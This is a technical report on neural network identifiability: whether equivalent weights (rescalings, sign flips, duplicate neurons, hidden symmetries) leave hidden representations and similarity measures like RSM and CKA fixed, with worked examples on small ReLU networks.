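# Does a neural network's function fix its hidden representations? Identifiability, equivalent weights and robustness to noise

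## Networks, functions and hidden representations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers have known since at least the early 1990s that two networks can have different parameters and still give the same output for every input. Such networks can also differ in the activity of the neurons between input and output, which people study to understand how a network works. Researchers have partly worked out how far the function a network computes determines this activity.

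### From a neuron to a function

Two activation functions matter most in this report. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Its graph has a corner at zero. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Tanh doesn't scale this way because it levels off, but changing the sign of its input changes the sign of its output, which isn't true of ReLU.

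Neurons sit in layers. Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and most of the exact theory concerns networks with only one. In such a network the output is a weighted sum of what the hidden neurons produce, and the weights in that sum are the readout weights. Written out,

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\sum_j \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_j),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input, $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the neuron's readout weights.

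A network's function is its map from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the network computes it. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) distinguish several senses in which a change of parameters can leave a network "the same". In the strictest sense, the output stays the same on all possible inputs. Below, "function-preserving" has this strictest meaning, and networks that differ by a function-preserving change are equivalent.

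The hidden representation is the activity of the hidden neurons over some set of inputs. It can be written as a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Each column is the whole layer's response to one input, and each row, which we call a "feature" here, is one neuron's activity across all the inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activity space (weighted mixtures of neurons) and circuit nodes as things that researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The single-neuron sense is the narrowest of these and the easiest to calculate with.

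### A network that computes |x|

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has one input $x$, two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1, no biases, and two readout weights both equal to 1:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|.$$

For a positive input the first neuron passes the number on and the second is silent. For a negative input the roles swap, and the second neuron turns −2 into 2. On four inputs the activity looks like this:

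| Input | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second neuron, ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two features are (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0, 0). A common way of summarising a table like this is the representational similarity matrix, or RSM. To fill it in, take two inputs, multiply their columns entry by entry and add up the products (the inner product). Inputs 1 and 2 have the columns (1, 0) and (2, 0), so their entry is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Inputs −2 and 2 have the columns (0, 2) and (2, 0), so their entry is 0. Doing this for every pair, in the order −2, −1, 1, 2, gives

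$$\mathrm{RSM}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&2\\0&0&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is a sum of one piece per neuron. The first neuron supplies the block at the bottom right, the second the block at the top left. Anyone shown only this matrix would say that the hidden layer separates positive numbers from negative ones, and would be right. (The function does the opposite, incidentally: −2 and 2 give the same output, while the hidden layer gives them nothing in common.)

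Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10. For positive $x$ the neuron's activity is ten times what it was, the readout takes a tenth of it, and the output is $|x|$ as before, on every input there is. But the first feature is now (0, 0, 10, 20), and the RSM has become

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0&0\\2&1&0&0\\0&0&100&200\\0&0&200&400\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry for inputs 1 and 2 has increased from 2 to 200. The layer responds equally strongly to 2 and −2 in the first network, but ten times as strongly to 2 as to −2 in the second. A reader of the matrix might well conclude, wrongly, that the second network treats positive numbers specially.

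### Three questions

Does the function fix the hidden representation? How do function-preserving changes alter it? And do they alter how robust the network is to noise?

The $|x|$ network already shows that a network's function does not fix its hidden representations, at least for ReLU neurons and without further conditions. The remaining questions are how much the representations can vary and whether some reasonable extra condition removes this freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in two-layer linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no activation function. These are simple enough that one can write down every set of weights that solves a given task. They found that networks with the same function can have very different hidden representations, and that networks with the same representation can have different functions. Theiss,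 Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, found the same dissociation in networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have an activation function. Both papers also describe conditions under which the RSM is unique. Their results don't depend on a particular training method, so they show which versions of a network are possible, but not which ones training tends to produce.

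Noise can enter a network through its inputs or its parameters. Input noise is a random change to the input. Networks that give the same output for every input also do so for noisy inputs, so their responses to input noise are identical. Parameter noise is a random change to the weights and biases, and it can affect equivalent networks differently. For example, one version of the $|x|$ network has a readout weight of 1 where the other has 0.1, and the same change to each weight need not affect the output equally. Braun and colleagues found that in linear networks, robustness to parameter noise is what links the hidden representation to the task.

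### Two people who need an answer

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside networks, usually investigate what a neuron is for by running many inputs through the network, recording the neuron's activity on each, and looking for a short description that matches. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts nearly all the existing ways of scoring such descriptions into one framework. Its central object, the neuron activation vector, is the feature as defined above. In the paper's example, there are six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and a neuron is active on the first three. One of the scores divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the description applies by the number where at least one of the two holds. "Dog" scores 0.67, "animal" scores 0.5, and "pet" scores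 a perfect 1.

"Pet" correctly describes the neuron, but it doesn't follow that the network's answers depend on whether something is a pet. If we added this neuron to a network and set its readout weights to zero, its activity would be the same on all six pictures and "pet" would still score 1, but no output would change. We can therefore have a perfect description of a feature and learn nothing from it about the network's function. This isn't a flaw in the scores, since Oikarinen and colleagues say they aim to describe which inputs activate a unit, and they treat the unit's effect on the output as a separate matter.

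Equivalent networks can differ in their hidden activity. A separate problem, easily confused with this one, is that a single network can have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this second problem in networks trained on simple Boolean functions (true-or-false rules) and small enough to list every candidate explanation. It reports that several circuits reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit admits several interpretations.

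The other person is a neuroscientist with recordings from an animal's brain and a trained network that might serve as a model of it. According to *STSBench*, this kind of work grew quickly after Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates. Later studies matched early layers of such networks to early visual areas and later layers to later ones. A recent example, *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, uses regression to predict the firing rate of single cells from each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and looks for the layer that predicts best. For 602 cells in the visual area V2, two middle layers predicted firing rates better than any earlier or later layer. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*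 applies the same idea to hearing. The best-matching layer tends to be deeper for recordings from outside the primary auditory area than for those from within it, although the spread within each area is broad compared with the difference between them.

A good match does not necessarily mean that the layer and the brain area do similar things. The method determines how much a function-preserving change would disturb the match. The factor of 10 from the $|x|$ example would not affect a plain regression on all the neurons of a layer, since the regression could give that neuron a coefficient ten times smaller and make the same prediction. The tree shrew study first reduces each layer to its 50 leading principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. Scaling a neuron up by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, which can bring its activity into those components and displace that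 of other neurons.

Representational similarity analysis is even more vulnerable. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a test of a model by comparing the table of distances between its responses with the same table for a measured brain region. The RSM contains this information and a little more, since distances can be computed from inner products. Theiss and colleagues compare two RSMs by correlating the entries above the diagonal, a common practice. For the two $|x|$ networks above, that correlation is about 0.64, though they compute the same function. It falls below 1 because the neurons were scaled unequally. Scaling both neurons by 10 would have left it at 1, because multiplying all entries by the same positive factor doesn't change a correlation.

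### Minimal networks and identifiable parameters

Some of this freedom comes from neurons that a network does not need. A network is minimal if no network with fewer neurons in the same layers can compute its function. The two-neuron $|x|$ network is minimal, because a single ReLU neuron has a graph that is flat on one side of its corner, and $|x|$ is flat nowhere. If we add a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3)$, with readout weight 0, the network still computes $|x|$ but is no longer minimal. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) gives a neuron with no readout as the simplest way for a tanh network to be non-minimal too, since removing the neuron leaves the function unchanged. The third neuron still changes the RSM. Its feature is (1, 2, 4, 5), which raises the entry for inputs −2 and 2 from 0 to 5.

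The other term, "identifiable", describes parameters. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, ask whether the map from inputs to outputs uniquely specifies a network's architecture, weights and biases. Strictly, it never does, because the neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing the function. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, as above. These two changes are the trivial symmetries of ReLU networks. Parameters are identifiable if the function determines them up to the trivial symmetries, so that any other network of the same shape with the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy.

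The two-neuron $|x|$ network passes this test. A ReLU neuron that contributes anything beyond a constant puts exactly one corner into the graph. The graph of $|x|$ has a single corner, at zero, and one neuron cannot produce it alone, so both neurons must have their corner there. One must be active for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$, or the graph would be flat on one side. To give slopes of −1 and 1, each neuron's readout weight must be 1 divided by the absolute value of its incoming weight. The only remaining choices are the order of the neurons and the scale of each.

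The parameters of this network are therefore identifiable, but its RSM is still not fixed. If the first incoming weight is $c$, the RSM entry for inputs 1 and 2 is $2c^2$, which can be any positive number. With only two neurons, the function does fix the shape of each feature and the positions of the zeros, because the representations of positive and negative inputs never overlap at any scale. With an extra neuron, even those zeros can become nonzero, as the entry of 5 above shows.

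This report first establishes what must stay the same when a network is changed, since a network that gives the same answers on its training images may give different ones elsewhere. It then lists the changes that keep the function and presents the theorems on when the function determines the weights. It uses these results to ask how far features can move, and whether a rule such as preferring small weights picks out one of the equivalent versions. The report then examines noise, first by calculation on the $|x|$ network and then through measurements on trained networks, including networks with weights rounded to a few digits. It ends with what someone may conclude from a trained network's hidden layer, which depends on all the earlier results.

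## Deciding what must stay the same

Before we can say that two networks compute the same thing in different ways, we must decide how much their functions have to agree and which differences between their hidden layers count. Most exact theorems assume agreement on every input. In practice, we may only have the networks' outputs on a test set, or just their accuracies. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of them.

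### Four strengths of "same function"

The strictest choice is to require two networks to give the same output on every input. For the two-neuron $|x|$ network, only the order and scale of the neurons can then change.

A weaker choice asks for agreement wherever data can occur. Suppose that $x$ is a length and never falls below 1. Then the network

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

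gives $|x|$ on every input it will meet. For −2 it gives 0 instead of 2, but no length is −2. The hidden layer has changed by more than order and scale. Inputs 1 and 2 used to have the columns (1, 0) and (2, 0), with the second neuron silent on both, and they now have (2, 0) and (3, 1).

Agreement on average is much weaker than this. Zhao and colleagues define a "distribution symmetry" as a change of parameters that preserves an expected value over the data. If $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often, $wx$ averages 0 for every $w$, so preserving this average does not constrain $w$.

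The third choice is agreement on a finite training set. With training inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the network

$$1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$$

produces the right outputs 2, 1, 1 and 2. Between −1 and 1 it is flat, so at 0 it gives 1 where $|x|$ gives 0. Both its hidden neurons are silent on −1 and 1, and every off-diagonal entry of its RSM is 0. A larger layer has more room still. If it has at least as many neurons as there are training inputs, and no input's column is a weighted sum of the others, then some set of readout weights gives any outputs one likes on those inputs. The incoming weights can then be almost anything.

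Some of the extra freedom doesn't affect the hidden activity on the training inputs. Braun and colleagues give the example of a linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and a single training example, whose second coordinate is 0. The output is $a(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$. Training fixes the product $aw_1$ but leaves $w_2$ free, because $w_2$ is multiplied by zero. Changing $w_2$ changes the output for new inputs with a nonzero second coordinate and, as a later calculation shows, the effect of noise in that coordinate, but it doesn't change the hidden activity on the training example. More generally, in their two-layer linear networks, fixing the whole map from inputs to outputs by choosing the smallest one that fits the data leaves the hidden representations of the training inputs as free as before.

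Finally, we can require only that the predicted labels stay the same. The previous two choices limited the inputs on which the outputs must agree, while this one allows the outputs themselves to differ. For example, if a classifier calls an input "large" when the network's output exceeds 1.5, the functions $|x|$ and $x^2-0.75$ give the same label on every input. Requiring equal probabilities is stricter than requiring equal labels but looser than requiring equal outputs. Many classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix therefore changes the outputs but not the probabilities. We will later discuss a classifier of handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST dataset, that keeps its labels while its hidden layer takes a quite different shape.

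### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so it matters whether networks that nearly agree must have similar weights. A small change of weights makes only a small change to the function on any bounded set of inputs, but a small change to the function can require a large change of weights. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, constructed network functions that shrink towards zero everywhere while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit. Their result holds for any activation function that is not constant and has a bounded slope.

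Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give a ReLU example with two inputs. Holding the second input at 1 makes it a bias and reduces the example to

$$s_k(x)=k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(kx)-k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(kx-\tfrac{1}{k^2}\right).$$

For $k=100$, this function is 0 up to $x=0$, climbs with a slope of 10,000 over the next millionth, and then stays at 0.01. It therefore never differs by more than 0.01 from the output of a network with all its weights at zero. But the slope changes by 10,000 at each of the graph's two corners, and a two-neuron network has to use one neuron for each corner. The change of slope that a neuron causes is the size of its incoming weight times the size of its readout weight, so in any equivalent set of weights at least one of the two must be 100 or more. The hidden activity also differs greatly, since at $x=1$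 both neurons are at about 100, compared with 0 in the other network. As $k$ increases, the functions get closer together while the weights get further apart.

Berner and colleagues study when this cannot happen, a property called inverse stability. Take a network with parameters $\Gamma$ that computes $\mathcal R(\Gamma)$, and a nearby function $g$. Inverse stability requires parameters $\Phi$ that compute $g$ exactly and satisfy

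$$\|\Phi-\Gamma\|_\infty\le s\,\|g-\mathcal R(\Gamma)\|^{\alpha},$$

where $s$ and $\alpha$ are fixed numbers and the left side is the largest change in any single parameter. Since $\Phi$ can be any of the equivalent versions, reordering and rescaling are not enough to make the condition fail.

Comparing outputs alone does not detect the step above, because it is steep only over a tiny interval. Comparing slopes as well rules it out, but Berner and colleagues show that other failures remain. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $(r,0)$ and readout weight 0, so the network computes zero. For large $k$, the function $\frac1k\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is close to zero in both value and slope. But to compute it, the neuron has to turn towards the second input, and its first weight must change from $r$ to 0. Two neurons that point in the same direction cause a similar problem, because one of them may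 have to turn away to produce a tiny new term. Neurons that point in opposite directions can cancel each other, so a network with large weights can compute a small function.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, excluding these cases is enough. The bound holds with $s=4$ and $\alpha=\frac12$ if each neuron's incoming and readout weights have equal size and no two neurons point in the same or opposite directions in the way the theorem forbids. For example, if the two networks' slopes differ by at most 0.01 everywhere, some version of the second network has every parameter within 0.4 of the first network's.

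The $|x|$ network, with incoming weights 1 and −1, breaks the rule against opposite directions. Berner and colleagues fix this by adding two constant inputs, 1 and −1, and requiring positive weights on both. We can then write $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+1-1)$, whose incoming weights (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) are not opposite. However, the slopes now have to be close in all three inputs, including the two that never vary in use. Berner and colleagues leave open the case of networks with more hidden layers. Nearly equal outputs on a test set are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that two trained networks have nearly equal weights or hidden layers.

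### What counts as the same representation

The narrowest choice treats two hidden layers as the same if they differ only in the order of their neurons. A slightly wider choice also ignores how strongly each neuron responds, as matching neurons by the correlation of their features does.

A rotation mixes neurons while keeping all the lengths and angles between activity vectors. Rotating the hidden activity of the $|x|$ network by 45 degrees turns its two features into

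$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)}{\sqrt2}=\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)}{\sqrt2}=\frac{|x|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotation leaves every entry of the RSM unchanged. (A ReLU layer could not produce the first of these features, which is sometimes negative, but a layer with another activation function could.) However, the description "active for positive numbers" no longer fits the first neuron after the rotation. Two layers can therefore have identical RSMs even if they have no neurons in common.

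The broadest common choice is to treat two representations as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, meaning a mixing of neurons that a second mixing can undo. These maps include reorderings and rotations, as well as rescaling each neuron separately, which is not a rotation.

Common measures of similarity build in one or another of these choices. The correlation between two RSMs ignores rotations, reflections and a common rescaling of the whole layer. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does too. Its linear form first subtracts each neuron's average activity, then computes the two tables of inner products $K$ and $L$ and compares them by

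$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It is also unaffected by a constant added to a neuron's activity, because of the subtraction. Linear regression from one layer to another is unaffected by any invertible linear map, including the tenfold scaling of one neuron that lowered the RSM correlation to 0.64 in the $|x|$ example. The same scaling lowers CKA to 0.92 on that example's four inputs.

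Unlike the other two measures, regression can give a different result depending on which layer is used to predict the other. The hidden layer of the $|x|$ network predicts the output perfectly, but the output explains only about 9% of the variance of the first neuron over the same four inputs, because the output is the same for 2 and −2. If one layer predicts another well, it contains the other's information and perhaps much more.

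### Do separately trained networks agree?

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, put an error tolerance and a choice of permitted transformations into one definition. They consider all the parameter settings that minimise a model's expected loss on unlimited data. The hidden representation is statistically $\epsilon$-nearly identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for any two such settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the class contains some $h$ with

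$$\|f_\theta-h\circ f_{\theta'}\|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $f_\theta$ maps an input to the hidden activity, and the norm is the largest distance over the inputs that the data can produce. So retraining gives the same representation up to $h$ and an error of $\epsilon$. Structural identifiability also requires the activity to come close to some cause of the data, such as the position of an object in a picture. Fitting a straight line to points from a curve meets only the first requirement. With enough data, the fit gives the same line every time, but that line does not match the curve.

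An earlier theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma covers the last hidden layer of classifiers and of language models that predict the next token. If two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities, and their output weights are varied enough, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear map. According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and co-authors later found that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two predicted distributions, does not guarantee similar last layers. The ReLU step fails in much the same way.

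The new theorem reaches earlier layers, from which the rest of the network computes the output by a nonlinear map $g$. It assumes that $g$ is smooth and invertible, that it stretches or shrinks the distance between neighbouring points by a factor of at most $1+L$, and that the hidden activity fills a convex region. If two networks have the same output, one can go from the first hidden layer to the output and back down into the second hidden layer. Each leg distorts distances by at most $1+L$, so the whole trip distorts them by at most $(1+L)^2=1+2L+L^2$. A map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), which gives

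$$\epsilon=c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is the diameter of the region of hidden activity, and $c_D$ depends only on its dimension $D$.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about $g$. A neuron that is ten times as active needs a readout weight a tenth as large, and a map that shrinks distances tenfold violates the assumption unless $L$ is at least 9. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on rescaling. It doesn't cover the $|x|$ network, since the readout sends the hidden vectors (0, 2) and (2, 0) to the same output. The bound is also very loose. In three dimensions $c_D$ is about 18.8, so a distortion of 1% gives an $\epsilon$ of about 2.7 diameters. This guarantees nothing, because two regions of that diameter that share a point are never more than 2 diameters apart. To bring $\epsilon$ below one diameter, the distortion must stay under about 0.14%. The theorem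 is therefore better treated as a prediction of a trend than as a guarantee for a real network.

Nelson and colleagues test for that trend with pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each autoencoder compresses MNIST images into the values of two hidden neurons. Its activation function multiplies negative numbers by a leak, which ranges from 0 (a ReLU) to 1 (a linear network). They ran 60 pairs and dropped 11 that reconstructed poorly. The less the decoder distorted distances, the better the two representations matched after the rigid motion that best aligned them. Perfect agreement is expected at a leak of 1, where the layers preserve distances by construction, so the evidence comes from leaks between 0 and 1.

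They also compared public pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data, though one pair differed in size. Each error below is the average distance between the two networks' activity after the best transformation of that kind, divided by the largest distance between any two activity vectors. Masked autoencoders reconstruct missing parts of their input.

| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid motion and common scaling | Any linear map |
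|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In three of the four pairs, a rigid motion roughly halves the error that remains after reordering. The geometry of the layer seems to be more reproducible than its individual neurons, which makes it harder to apply a description of one neuron to a retrained network. I would not rely heavily on the sizes of these errors. They were measured on the training data, a wider class of transformations can hardly fit worse than a narrower one, and comparing the errors with the largest distance makes them look small. The Pythia and ResNet-18 measurements also come from the last hidden layer, where the older theorem already applies, so only the autoencoder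 rows are relevant to the new theorem.

Part of the remaining mixing can be undone without looking at the second network. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for combinations of neurons whose activities are as statistically independent as possible. It achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement that the best rigid motion makes over reordering. On four image datasets with known causes, ICA also raised an autoencoder's average score for how well each hidden coordinate tracks a single cause from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method in the comparison scored 0.59. These scores are evidence for structural identifiability, but they come from settings where researchers knew the causes and could use them to select the models.

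The table pairs each choice with a question that it suits. The first four rows concern the function and the last four the representation.

| What must stay the same | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Output on every input | What does the function alone imply about the weights? |
| Output wherever data can occur | How else could a network do this job on the inputs it will actually meet? |
| Output on the training set | Which hidden layers are compatible with a perfect fit to these data? |
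| Predicted labels | Could someone who sees only the decisions tell the networks apart? |
| Activity, up to reordering | Does each neuron have a counterpart with the same activity? |
| Activity, up to reordering and rescaling of neurons | Does a description of which inputs activate a neuron carry over? |
| Activity, up to rotation (RSM correlation or CKA, which also ignore common scaling) | Do both layers place the same inputs close together? |
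| Activity, up to any invertible linear map (regression in both directions) | Can a linear readout get the same information from both layers? |

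## Changes of weights that leave the function unchanged

Two networks can have different weights in many ways and still compute the same function in the strictest sense, giving equal outputs on every input. For networks with one hidden layer, the known changes of weights that preserve the function fit in one table. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek and colleagues, 2021) described those that work with any activation function, and *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli and colleagues, 2024) added others that depend on the activation function. Theiss and colleagues refined both lists and derived a test for whether such changes can turn one given network into another.

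### A catalogue for one hidden layer

We write a neuron as $(\mathbf{w},b,\mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is its incoming weights, $b$ its bias and $\mathbf{a}$ its readout weights. In the table, a copy of a neuron has the same $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, and a flipped copy has $-\mathbf{w}$ and $-b$. Either can have any readout weights. The sigmoid function is $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1.

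| Change | Rule | Activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Neurons swap places | Any | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) |
| Positive rescaling | (w, b, a) becomes (cw, cb, a/c), with c > 0 | ReLU, leaky ReLU | ReLU(x) = 0.1 ReLU(10x) |
| Sign flip | (w, b, a) becomes (−w, −b, −a) | Odd ones, such as tanh | 2 tanh(3x + 1) = −2 tanh(−3x − 1) |
| Cancelling group | Add copies whose readouts sum to 0 | Any | 5 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x) − 3 tanh(x) = 0 |
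| Duplicates | Replace a neuron by copies whose readouts sum to a | Any | tanh(x) = 0.3 tanh(x) + 0.7 tanh(x) |
| Constant neurons | Add neurons with w = 0 whose contributions cancel | Any | ReLU(2) − 2 ReLU(1) = 0 |
| Linear group | Add copies and flipped copies whose readouts sum to 0 | Even-linear | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x |
| Linear duplicates | Replace a neuron by copies and flipped copies whose readouts sum to a | Even-linear | ½ ReLU(x) + ½ ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − ½x |
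| Constant group | Add copies and flipped copies with equal total readouts | Constant-odd | s(x) + s(−x) = 1 |
| Constant duplicates | Replace a neuron by copies and flipped copies whose total readouts differ by a | Constant-odd | 2s(x) + s(−x) = s(x) + 1 |

The changes in the last four rows usually add a straight line or a constant to the output. They preserve the function only in combinations where these additions cancel.

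Reordering and sign flips give a finite but often large number of versions. Ten tanh neurons have 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 sign patterns, which makes about 3.7 billion versions of the same network. Rescaling gives a continuous range of versions. It works only if the activation satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$, which means its graph consists of two straight half-lines that meet at the origin. ReLU satisfies this, as does leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, does not, because it maps 1 to about 0.84 and 2 to about 1.95 rather than 1.68.

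The survey by Zhao and colleagues also covers activations whose output scales by a power of $c$ when their input scales by $c$. A squared ReLU multiplies its output by 9 when its input triples, so tripling the incoming weights and dividing the readout weights by 9 leaves the function unchanged.

The simplest cancelling group is a single neuron with readout 0. Larger groups cancel because their neurons all have the same activity and their readouts sum to zero. Theiss and colleagues require that no smaller part of a group cancels on its own, so four neurons with the same activity and readouts 1, −1, 2 and −2 count as two groups of two.

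The readout weights of two duplicate neurons can take any values with the same sum. The table's example uses 0.3 and 0.7, but 5 and −4, or 1,000 and −999, would give the same function. A neuron can therefore have a very large readout weight while its copy cancels nearly all of its effect, so one neuron's weights alone are not enough to tell how much it matters to the output.

### Flipped copies and the activations that allow them

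The last four rows of the table depend on how $\sigma(z)$ relates to $\sigma(-z)$. Any function $\sigma$ is the sum of an even part $e(z) = \frac{1}{2}(\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z))$, which is the same at $z$ and $-z$, and an odd part $o(z) = \frac{1}{2}(\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z))$, which changes sign.

An activation is even-linear if its odd part is a straight line $mz$. ReLU is an example, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12 z$. An activation is constant-odd if its even part is a constant $c$. The sigmoid is an example with $c=\tfrac12$, and tanh is an example with $c=0$ because it is odd.

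Now take some copies of a neuron with total readout $\mathbf{a}_+$ and some flipped copies with total readout $\mathbf{a}_-$. Together they contribute

$$(\mathbf{a}_++\mathbf{a}_-)\,e(z)+(\mathbf{a}_+-\mathbf{a}_-)\,o(z).$$

If the activation is even-linear and the two totals sum to zero, only a straight line remains, which is the linear group of the table. If the activation is constant-odd and the two totals are equal, only a constant remains. For tanh that constant is 0, so a constant group contributes nothing by itself. A purely even activation, such as a Gaussian bump, has $m=0$, so its linear groups also contribute nothing. With an even activation, flipping the signs of a single neuron's incoming weights and bias also leaves the function unchanged, with no change to the neuron's readout.

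Theiss and colleagues show with a tent-shaped function that these changes matter even when a network has no spare neurons. The tent is 0 outside the interval from −1 to 1 and rises to 1 at $x=0$. Three ReLU neurons compute it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Flip a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and bias but keep its readout $a$, and its contribution falls by $az$. For the three neurons here, $az$ is $x+1$, $-2x$ and $x-1$. These add up to 0, so all three neurons can flip together:

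$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+1).$$

At $x=0.5$, for instance, the first version gives 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5 and the second gives 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. None of the three lines is zero and no two cancel, so flipping only one or two of the neurons would change the function.

The tent has three corners and a ReLU neuron makes at most one, so both versions are minimal. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other, because rescaling cannot change the sign of an incoming weight. A hidden symmetry is a function-preserving change that these trivial symmetries cannot produce. The tent network has one, so its parameters are not identifiable, whereas those of the two-neuron $|x|$ network are. Flipping both neurons of the $|x|$ network also preserves its function, but it only swaps them. In the tent network, the change greatly alters the hidden layer. For the input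 2, the first version's neurons have activity 3, 2 and 1, while the second version's all have activity 0.

Sigmoid neurons can flip in a similar way. Since $s(-z)=1-s(z)$, flipping a neuron's incoming weights, bias and readout together lowers the output by its readout $a$. A set of sigmoid neurons can therefore flip if their readouts sum to zero, as in

$$s(x)-s(x+1)=s(-x-1)-s(-x).$$

A network with an output bias is freer still, because the bias can absorb the constant and each neuron can then flip alone.

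Theiss and colleagues classify all 21 activation functions of a single number in JAX, a widely used programming library. One of them is the identity, which makes the network linear. The other 20 are these:

| Class | Activations | Changes they allow besides those open to any activation |
|---|---|---|
| Even-linear, with rescaling | ReLU, leaky ReLU | Positive rescaling, linear groups and duplicates |
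| Even-linear, without rescaling | GELU, SiLU, hard SiLU, softplus, squareplus, sparseplus, log-sigmoid | Linear groups and duplicates |
| Constant-odd, constant ½ | Sigmoid, hard sigmoid, sparse sigmoid | Constant groups and duplicates |
| Odd | Tanh, hard tanh, softsign | Sign flips, constant groups and duplicates |
| Neither | ELU, CELU, SELU, Mish, ReLU6 | None |

GELU and SiLU belong to the second row for the same reason. Each multiplies $z$ by an S-shaped curve equal to ½ plus an odd function. An odd function times $z$ is even, so the product is $\tfrac12 z$ plus an even function. If we replace ReLU with GELU in the two tent networks, the output becomes a smooth bump, but the two versions still agree exactly. Switching from ReLU to GELU removes the rescaling symmetry but keeps this hidden symmetry.

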